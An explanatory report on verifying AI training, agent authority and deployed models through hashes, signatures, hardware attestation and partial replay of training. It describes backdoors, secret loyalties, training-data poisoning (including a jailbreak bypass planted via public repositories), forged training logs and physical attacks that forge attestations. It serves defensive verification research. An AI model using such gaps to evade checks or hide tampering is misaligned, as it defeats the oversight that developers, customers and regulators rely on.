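# Certifying the integrity of AI systems: verifying how a model was trained, what it may do and which model is deployed

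## What is being certified, and what the checks are built from

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Few of the people who rely on a model see it being trained. A bank or a ministry usually uses the model over the internet, through the company that trained it or another company that hosts it, and has to rely on that company's claims about the model. Methods for certifying the integrity of AI systems aim to replace this reliance with evidence that an outsider can check. The prover makes a claim about a system and supplies evidence for it. The verifier checks the evidence and need not trust the prover.

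The claims are of three kinds:

- the training claim: this data and this procedure produced these weights
- the authority claim: this agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools (sending mail, say, or making payments), may do only these things
- the serving claim: this service runs that model, with those standing instructions.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of the training claim for cloud customers. A customer sends a provider a dataset and settings for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and can use the result only through the provider's interface. The customer already trusts a published fingerprint of the starting weights. The claim is that the final weights came from a stated number of training steps on that dataset, under those settings, from that starting point. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and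 colleagues, 2026) presents a check for scientists who want to build on a colleague's trained model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers states that have agreed to rules on large-scale AI development, where a verifier would repeat parts of a prover's training run.

The authority claim matters to anyone who delegates some of their powers to an agent, and to the shop or bank that must decide whether to honour the agent's request. Good training alone does not establish what the agent is authorised to do. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that safeguards inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system must provide its own assurances.

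Customers and providers both have reason to want the serving claim checked. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that host the Kimi K2 model, in which some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics of how the model called its tools. It also cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. A provider can therefore break the serving claim by accident, as well as by model substitution, which is serving a different or altered model under the advertised name. To make the claim checkable, *DiFR* lists what a specification must fix: the weights, the numerical precision, the settings by which the software picks each word, and the seed of its random numbers. The claim must also cover the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, because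 the model reads it too. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider that fine-tunes faithfully may still misbehave when it answers questions, and the reverse, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for another.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

The definition of AI integrity used here comes from *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. An AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. A developer can therefore openly retrain a model without damaging its integrity, but such secret changes damage it even when made by an executive with full access rights.

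Integrity has long been one of the three aims of information security, alongside confidentiality and availability. Theft of the weights is a failure of confidentiality, and an outage is a failure of availability. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already have a market incentive to maintain availability, since an outage costs money the same day. They add that confidentiality at least has a published framework of threats and defences, while integrity had none when they wrote. They are particularly concerned about government agencies, which now use models in intelligence analysis, software development and military work.

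Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or makes it waste computing power, and ordinary performance tests find it fairly easily. Subversion makes a model work for the attacker. Its mildest form is a systematic political slant, which standard evaluations can also detect. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is harder to find. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests in any situation, is the hardest to find. Banerjee and Aarne placed sophisticated secret loyalties in the near future, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that proof-of-concept versions already exist in models with public weights.

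An inspector can read the code of ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an attacker who slips poisoned examples into that data leaves no obvious traces in the finished system. This is one reason to keep evidence about the training itself.

### What happens in a training run

At each training step, the program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the data, and measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which describes how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The new weights depend on the old weights, the batch, the settings and the optimizer state, a running summary of earlier gradients. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. Anyone who has a checkpoint, its optimizer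 state and the list of batches that followed can redo the training up to the next checkpoint without repeating the whole run.

One of the networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained has about 500,000 weights. Its training took 25 passes through 170,000 rows of data in batches of 128, or roughly 33,000 steps. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and no verifier can look through such a run by eye.

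### Hashes, Merkle trees, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who holds the 64 characters can therefore recognise a file of several hundred gigabytes and detect a change to a single number in it. Hashing a file that large takes time, so Jin and colleagues cut the data into chunks, hash them in parallel and combine the results into a single hash.

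A Merkle tree does the same for many files at once. With eight checkpoints, the prover hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then one. This last hash, the root, commits the prover to all eight checkpoints. If the verifier asks for the third checkpoint, the prover sends it with three hashes: one for the fourth checkpoint, one for the first pair and one for the last four. The verifier can then recompute the root and check that it matches. For a million checkpoints, twenty hashes are enough. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the scientist posts one root for each pass through the data, keeps the few checkpoints that the verifier asks for and deletes the others. They calculate that this reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

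A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can swap the data later. Two people can use one to toss a coin by telephone. Ann sends Ben the hash of the word "heads" followed by a long random number. Ben tosses the coin and announces the result. Ann then reveals the word and the number, and Ben checks them against the hash. The random number prevents Ben from working out the call before he tosses, and Ann cannot change her call afterwards because it would no longer match the hash. Similarly, when a training run is checked, the prover commits to the checkpoints before a random draw decides which of them the verifier will examine. A prover who knew the draw in advance could do only the training that would be examined and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues propose to take the draw from something that does not yet exist at the time of the commitment, such as the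 next block of a blockchain.

A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. For example, a laboratory can publish a public key, keep the matching private key secret, and use the private key to sign the statement "the weights of our June release have this hash". A customer who downloads the weights computes their hash and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has replaced the weights, the hash will not match. If they have also changed the statement, the signature check will fail, because making a new signature takes the private key. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can also hold a private key and sign a statement of which program it has loaded. A laboratory can still sign a false statement, but it will then find it hard to deny having signed it.

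Signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve in a reasonable time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses. However, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports separate research by Anthropic that weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA, without breaking either in practice. The US National Security Agency now wants operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they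 use, which include signature algorithms. In its advisory, the agency treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength. This advice is also relevant to AI records, because someone may want to check a signed training record many years after the run.

### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

With exact arithmetic, a verifier could repeat the training and compare hashes. In practice, this fails even when everyone is honest. One reason is that training usually starts from random weights, and runs with different starting weights end at different, equally valid models. A verifier can avoid this by starting from the prover's checkpoint and using the prover's list of batches, but the hashes still may not match because of rounding differences.

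Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20, which comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Computing 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) instead gives 0.1. In the same article, adding one list of eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produces 102 different totals.

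Small differences of this kind can change what a model writes. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), which should remove randomness. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

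Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers to the same request vary because servers process many users' requests together. The size of the group changes with the traffic, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different group sizes. Many people had instead blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. With kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) that keep to one order whatever the group size, all 1,000 answers were the same. These kernels are slower, and in a test on a smaller Qwen3 model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the overhead to about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

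The same holds for training. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of about one part in 10,000 between the gradients of repeated runs with ordinary kernels, and none with deterministic ones. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made the training software of a frontier model deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction of large models is a matter of engineering and cost, and that no fundamental limit prevents it. That seems right when the prover and verifier use the same chips and software. When they do not, Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still have to compare results statistically and accept small deviations, which would let through any tampering that changes the result by less than the accepted deviation.

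### Checking a sample of the steps

Repeating a whole training run costs about as much as the run did, so verifiers repeat a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the steps is false, in the sense that the recorded result is not what the recorded inputs produce. One step drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws k steps, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − f)^k, and the chance of catching at least one false step is therefore

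1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this comes to about 95%. The result does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work equally well on a run of a billion steps, which is why spot checks are so attractive.

Before the idea was applied to AI, Ateniese and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, worked out the same odds for customers checking whether a storage company still holds their files intact. Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on training runs where the prover had skipped part of the work and made up the record, checking ten segments of 50 steps in each run. With 30% of a run made up, the formula predicts that at most 3% of such runs will pass, and 2 to 4% did. With 10% made up, it predicts at most 35%, and 31 to 49% passed, depending on the type of network. To catch 95% of runs with 10% made up, a verifier would need to check 29 segments.

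Spot checks are bad at catching changes to only a few steps. If one step in 100,000 is false, 300 checks find it 0.3% of the time, and to find it 95% of the time the verifier would have to repeat 95,000 steps, which is nearly the whole run. Ateniese and colleagues make the same point about single corrupted blocks in a stored file. This weakness is serious for AI because an attacker may not need to change many steps. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a prover plants a backdoor by altering a single segment, the verifier will miss it unless the random draw happens to include that segment. In their small runs, the chance of this was between 1.5% and 12%.

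### A correct procedure and a safe result

Evidence that a developer followed a procedure does not show that the result is safe. Allen and colleagues make a similar point using a weather report. A trusted computer can prove that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. The method of Nguyen and colleagues likewise checks only whether a run followed its declared plan, not how the scientist arrived at the plan. Good behaviour in tests also does not establish that the developer followed the declared procedure, because such tests cover only known kinds of threat, as Jin and colleagues observe.

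In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the developers of the DeepSeek R1 model used those repositories in training, and the text gave users a way to bypass the model's safety guardrails. If a developer declared such repositories as training data and trained on them exactly as declared, the hashes, signatures and a rerun of the training could all match the declaration, but the weights would still contain the bypass.

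## Signed records and hardware attestation

The simplest evidence that a developer can offer is a signed list of the datasets, code and settings used to train a model, along with a hash of the resulting weights. Anyone can check the signature in seconds, but they have to trust the developer that the list is accurate. Hardware attestation requires less trust in the developer, because a chip uses a key that the machine's owner does not hold to sign a statement of which program it loaded.

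### Signed lists

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers both the weights and the configuration files. Publishers can use their own key or sign through Sigstore, a free service that many open-source software projects use. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties a new key to that account, and enters the signature in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived key for a thief to steal, and can search the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

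Developers also describe their models in model cards and their datasets in datasheets. A model card lists a model's intended uses, training data, training settings and test results. A datasheet explains where the data came from and how they were cleaned and labelled. Google and Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, both use these documents. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, point out that the developer writes the card and the reader has to trust it. Hugging Face partly addresses this by having a trusted certifier run the tests and sign the results, but the certifier can only vouch for what it can compute itself, which excludes facts about a dataset that the developer will not disclose.

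An AI bill of materials is a more systematic record, modelled on the parts lists used in manufacturing. It lists the training data, code, procedure and computing power, and the hash of the weights ties the list to one model. The US Army asked industry for information on such documents in November 2023. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that a bill of materials is harder to check for AI than for ordinary software, because someone would have to train the model again. Retraining is expensive and, without deterministic software, usually gives different weights.

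A signature identifies the author of such a record and reveals later changes, but it does not make the record true. For example, a laboratory might sign a model card stating that the training data contained no medical records. If the data did include a hospital's files, the signature would still be valid. The signed card would be useful in a dispute, or where the law requires a summary of the training data, but only after someone had discovered the files by other means.

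### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what a machine has loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the steps for AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others) from the cloud company's own software. Intel's equivalent, TDX, has a similar structure. For example, a hospital that wants a model on a rented server to summarise patient records could use attestation to get evidence that the server is running the agreed program before it sends any records.

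The process starts with a measured boot, in which the machine hashes its software as it loads. A small security processor on the AMD chip starts before the main processor cores. It loads the virtual machine's initial memory block by block, and updates a running hash, called the digest, for each block:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the block, its address, its type, its access permissions)

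SHA-384 is a hash function from the same family as SHA-256. Each digest includes the one before it, so the final value changes if anyone alters a byte, moves a block or loads the blocks in another order. The digest typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the files needed at start-up, the boot settings and the initial state of the processor. It leaves out whatever the machine loads later, such as files on a disk or code from the network. This normally includes the weights of a large model, so the measured program has to hash them itself and add the hash to the report.

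The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from fuses set in the chip during manufacture. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. The report is about one kilobyte long and contains the digest, the firmware versions, the chip's identity and the security settings. It also has 64 bytes that the running program can fill with any data, such as the hash of the weights or of a longer document that lists several things.

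The hospital's software acts as the verifier. It first checks the signature against AMD's certificates. It also checks that the 64 bytes reflect a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report, and that debugging is switched off. It then compares the digest and the firmware versions with the values it expects. If everything matches, the hospital can release the patient records. The program generates a key pair and includes the hash of the public key in the report. The hospital encrypts the records to that public key so that only the attested program can read them.

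This comparison requires a trustworthy list of expected values. Ideally, the source code is public, so anyone can compile it into exactly the same program, compute the digest and check it against the list. Cloud companies do not always make this possible. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the expected measurements, but does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine runs the firmware Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does. Microsoft has published the source code of a comparable layer in its Azure cloud, but according to the essay, customers cannot verify that the running program was built from that code.

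### What a GPU adds

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the main processor's protected area. A report from the main processor alone therefore misses most of the work of training or running a model. Some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an H100 with an Intel processor that supports TDX. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and produces a separate signed attestation, which the program on the main processor includes in its evidence. When the machine starts, the two chips also exchange keys and set up an encrypted connection, so that the program keeps using the GPU it checked.

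The verifier now needs expected values from both Intel and Nvidia, and must trust both companies' hardware. If someone connects an ordinary GPU instead, the GPU attestation will be missing and the verifier can reject the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including swapping GPUs, from their threat model.

### Attesting a training run

Attestation lets a verifier check a training claim without repeating any of the training, whereas replay requires repeating at least part of it. The training program runs inside the protected environment, hashes its inputs and outputs, and obtains a signature that links them.

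AICert, the proof of concept that Aguirre and Millet describe, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and the company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, in place of a TEE. The TPM records hashes of the firmware, boot software and important system files as the machine starts. It then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. The output is a bill of materials backed by a record of the software that produced the model.

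AICert covers only fine-tuning and works with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It had not had an outside audit when its makers published it in July 2024, and they give no figure for overhead. They suggest that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list among its limitations that it does not detect poisoned data or models. The stated limitation is the better guide, since a hash identifies a dataset without showing whether it is harmful.

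Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, turns the claims in a model card into attested statements. It runs in SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program. A measuring script reads and hashes the inputs, does the computation, hashes the output and has the hardware attest to the result. For training, the attestation binds the dataset, the model design and the settings to the finished weights. Other attestations cover statistics about the dataset (such as the ratio of men to women), a model's accuracy on a test set, and the fact that a given model produced a given answer.

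Because the same hash appears in several of these attestations, a verifier can combine them to establish that an answer came from certain weights, that those weights were trained on a certain dataset, and that the model reached a certain score on a named test. An outside organisation can add a signed certificate covering things a computer cannot measure, such as where the data came from.

Duddu and colleagues found that attesting a training run added at most 0.32% to its duration. The maximum was for the smallest model, where the extra work took 35 milliseconds in an 11-second run. The models were small, with at most 14.7 million weights, and the system did not use a GPU. Training a film-review classifier with under 2 million weights took 59 hours. Attesting single predictions added proportionally more time. For the smallest model, the prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and the measurement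 and attestation took 30 milliseconds. Attesting a signing key once and then using it for every prediction reduced the added time to 0.88 milliseconds.

PAL*M extends this approach to language models and GPUs. Its attestations also cover data preparation, fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) and whole chat sessions. Training data for a language model often does not fit into protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. The owner of the machine could change the data on the disk between a first check and its use. PAL*M therefore measures each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which multiplies together one large number for each record:

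multiset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

Here h turns a record and its position in the dataset into a number. Multiplying these numbers in a finite number system keeps the product at a fixed size. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if the disk supplies the wrong record for a requested position.

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed each operation inside the TEE with and without their measurements. The increases in the table are relative to the time without measurement.

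| Operation | TEE only | TEE with PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data read from disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data read from disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU exam questions, data read from disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
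| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Preparing 1% of the BookCorpus text collection, data read from disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations. This figure is lower partly because it is the added time divided by the total time, including the measurements. Even calculated this way, the overhead for the chat session is 11.4%. Measuring a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it. This is small compared with the 311 milliseconds per record for fine-tuning Llama, but large compared with the 4 milliseconds for data preparation. For a single prompt, most of the added time is spent hashing the model, and a longer session spreads that time over many answers.

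None of these figures include the overhead of running inside a TEE. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and the fine-tuned models have up to 8 billion. All of the experiments used one GPU. Each machine in a larger run could produce a proof for its part of the data, and the multiset hashes could be combined, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave verifying such a run to future work. These results are not yet enough to estimate the overhead of attestation for a frontier model trained on thousands of GPUs.

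### Attesting a deployed model

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of every software build used in the service in a public log from which it cannot remove entries undetected. It also publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers that attest to running software in the log. If Apple gave one user a special build without listing it publicly, that user's device would not send the request.

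To prevent tampering with the servers, Apple also photographs their components at high resolution before shipping, seals the machines and checks them again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. These measures make secret changes harder, but users still depend heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, and the user's device checks an attestation before it connects. Meta's Private Processing provides AI features for WhatsApp on servers protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. All three companies offer their services mainly to keep users' data private, but the same attestations can support the serving claim if they identify the weights as well as the software that runs them. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published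 a research report on answering users' requests inside trusted virtual machines.

Attestation can also protect a developer from its customer. Some companies and governments want to run a model on their own machines, and the developer then loses control of the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for this situation. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a manifest that lists the software and hardware allowed to use them. To get the decryption key, a server requests a fresh random number from a key broker and returns an attestation that includes it. The broker releases the key only if the attestation matches the manifest, and encrypts it so that only the attested program can open it.

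In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE distinguishes this decision from a model signature. The signature identifies the model a publisher released, while the manifest governs whether a particular machine may unlock it now. The manifest format can include an OpenSSF signature to link the two. The server must renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving the model and erase the key.

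The public demonstration is much weaker evidence than a test on real hardware. According to Pogorelec, it runs both the broker and the server's side in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved software and refused it for changed software. All 91 accompanying tests passed. They show that the decision logic works as written, but they use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. A developer who wants to rely on the standard would still need to test the machine that will hold the weights.

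### Trust in the chip and in the code

A verifier who relies on attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Asad and colleagues, trusting AMD's system means assuming that AMD has built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe and supplies genuine certificates, and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws. This requires less trust than relying on every administrator and program in a cloud, but a failure would affect many customers at once. In one failure of limited scale, researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which made it possible to forge reports for those chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that governments could force chip makers to hand over keys, but calls this speculative.

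Even a genuine report only identifies the code. Asad and colleagues note that if a virtual machine contains a backdoor, the hardware will still measure the machine correctly and the verifier will see a valid digest. Someone therefore has to examine the software before its digest goes on the list of expected values. The Weight Custody Manifest has the same limitation. Siddique observes that if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, attestation will not remove it.

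Training programs raise the same problem. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can show that a program for this method ran, but the program may contain a mistake.

### Physical access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, they forged attestations that passed the standard checks. The attack works on recent processors from both Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. The Laminator and PAL*M experiments used a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, a generation that Intel lists as affected.

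Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same view and said it planned no mitigations. Security researcher Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) are supposed to protect against. Asad and colleagues side with the manufacturers on the design. They say AMD's system treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but relies on the company to keep attackers away from the hardware.

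Which view is right depends on who owns the machine. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company may reasonably expect guards and locked rooms to keep strangers out. But a laboratory that trains a model on its own machines and offers attestations to a regulator has physical access to the hardware, as does a state that runs its own data centre under an international agreement. In these cases the verifier needs protection from the prover, who controls the building, and current attestations do not provide it.

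Neither company has published a complete repair for existing chips. In guidance on two related attacks, Intel (2025) recommends a memory integrity mode on its newer processors as additional protection against one of them, Battering RAM, but does not claim that this mode stops TEE.fail. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a lasting solution requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them as of 2026.

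The published workarounds are meant to show who manages a machine. Rezabek (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, points out that ordinary attestations certify what code is running but not where, so a forger can present a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. Rezabek's design links the attestation to a TPM in the data centre's machine. Intel instead lets owners sign for their processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines such an endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. Intel now ships the endorsements with its attestation software.

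Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm chips. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The verifier checks the usual attestation, then confirms that the processor's identifier appears in a certificate from that organisation. In tests on Intel chips, this added about 5 milliseconds. Rezabek's method takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to obtain a TPM report, depending on the type of TPM. Sakurai ran the Arm tests in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

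Ownership endorsements help a customer who trusts the owner but fears an impostor. They do not help if the owner is the attacker, and Sakurai explicitly excludes anyone who can reach the organisation's machines. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports Meta's statement that WhatsApp's service has protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from posing as its servers. A customer can also have several independent operators run the same job, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a different result. This supports integrity but harms confidentiality, because the data could leak from any of the operators. For AI, the comparison must also allow for rounding differences between the operators' machines.

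A forged attestation may also look valid. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest provides no way to tell whether a valid signature comes from the authorised chip or from someone who has extracted its key. An organisation that discovers a compromised machine can revoke the machine's certificate, but until then the key broker has no basis for refusing its requests.

### What the December 2026 statement means for signatures

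An attacker who could forge signatures by mathematics alone would have less need for physical access, so the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 is relevant to every method in this section. The weaknesses it discloses are mathematical, so correcting a faulty program will not remove them. The companies reported their findings to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries.

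The statement names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. AMD signs its SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm that is not one of the post-quantum standards, and Sigstore uses ECDSA by default. If a signature algorithm failed completely, an attacker could sign a false model manifest in a laboratory's name, or a false attestation in a chip's name, without access to the machine. A verifier would also need separate evidence of a signature's date to distinguish one made in 2026 from a later forgery. The statement does not establish that any of this is possible today.

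Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. A publisher can adopt a new signature algorithm by changing its software and signing its models again, but the owner of an AMD server cannot change the algorithm used for attestation reports, because AMD's security processor signs them and AMD certifies the keys.

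## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

To avoid relying on the chip that signs an attestation, a verifier can ask for a record of the training run and repeat parts of the run on other computers. Proof-of-learning is an early method of this kind. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) builds on it, and is Yonadav Shavit's proposal for verifying that large training runs comply with rules.

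### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two situations in mind. In one, a company finds its model in someone else's hands and wants to prove that it did the training. In the other, a company spreads its training over machines that it does not control and wants to know whether they did the work. The method has five steps:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. The prover also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the training settings.
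2. After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. Nobody else can then copy the log and claim to have trained the model first.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, a statistical test shows whether the weights look like draws from the declared distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, the verifier needs the log of that model as well.
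4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and reruns the k steps with the logged batches.
5. The verifier compares the result with the next logged checkpoint and accepts the segment if the distance between them is within a tolerance, δ:

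‖rerun weights − logged weights‖ ≤ δ

Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because updates in honest training tend to be small, and errors in an invented log should be easiest to see in the largest moves. The tolerance allows for rounding differences between machines running the same training. The right value depends on the hardware, model, data and segment length, so the verifier has to set it before the check. One rule of thumb is to use the average size of a few training updates.

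The log takes up a lot of space. A run of 100,000 steps with k = 1,000 needs 100 copies of the weights. A larger k saves space but makes each rerun longer. The dataset can stay private until there is a dispute, because the hashes in the log already fix its contents, but a check then reveals more of it than one might expect. If the verifier reruns a fraction r of each pass through the data, the share of the dataset that it can expect to see after E passes is

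1 − (1 − r)^E

For a tenth of each pass over ten passes, this comes to 65%.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as the training itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers used little computation to produce false logs that passed the check. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes the weakness to rounding differences, because a tolerance wide enough to accept them can also accept false results.

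Srivastava and colleagues try to do without a tolerance. The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the differences between machines. A few values lie so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds them up and another rounds them down. For these, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

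When honest runs of the same training produce identical weights, the two sides can compare hashes. If the roots of their Merkle trees differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the disputed interval. But the auditor still has to rerun the whole training, so the scheme is better suited to a client who already suspects a problem than to a regulator who wants to check many developers routinely.

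### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning concerns how much work the prover did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to establish which data produced the weights, even when the prover is willing to put more resources into a false record than the training required. The prover gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, all of which the verifier must keep secret.

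The first safeguard fixes the randomness before training starts. The prover hashes every example in the dataset, joins the hashes to a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public program uses this seed to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit in one example gives a different seed and an unrelated order, so a prover who has trained on one dataset has no efficient way to find another that would account for the same checkpoints.

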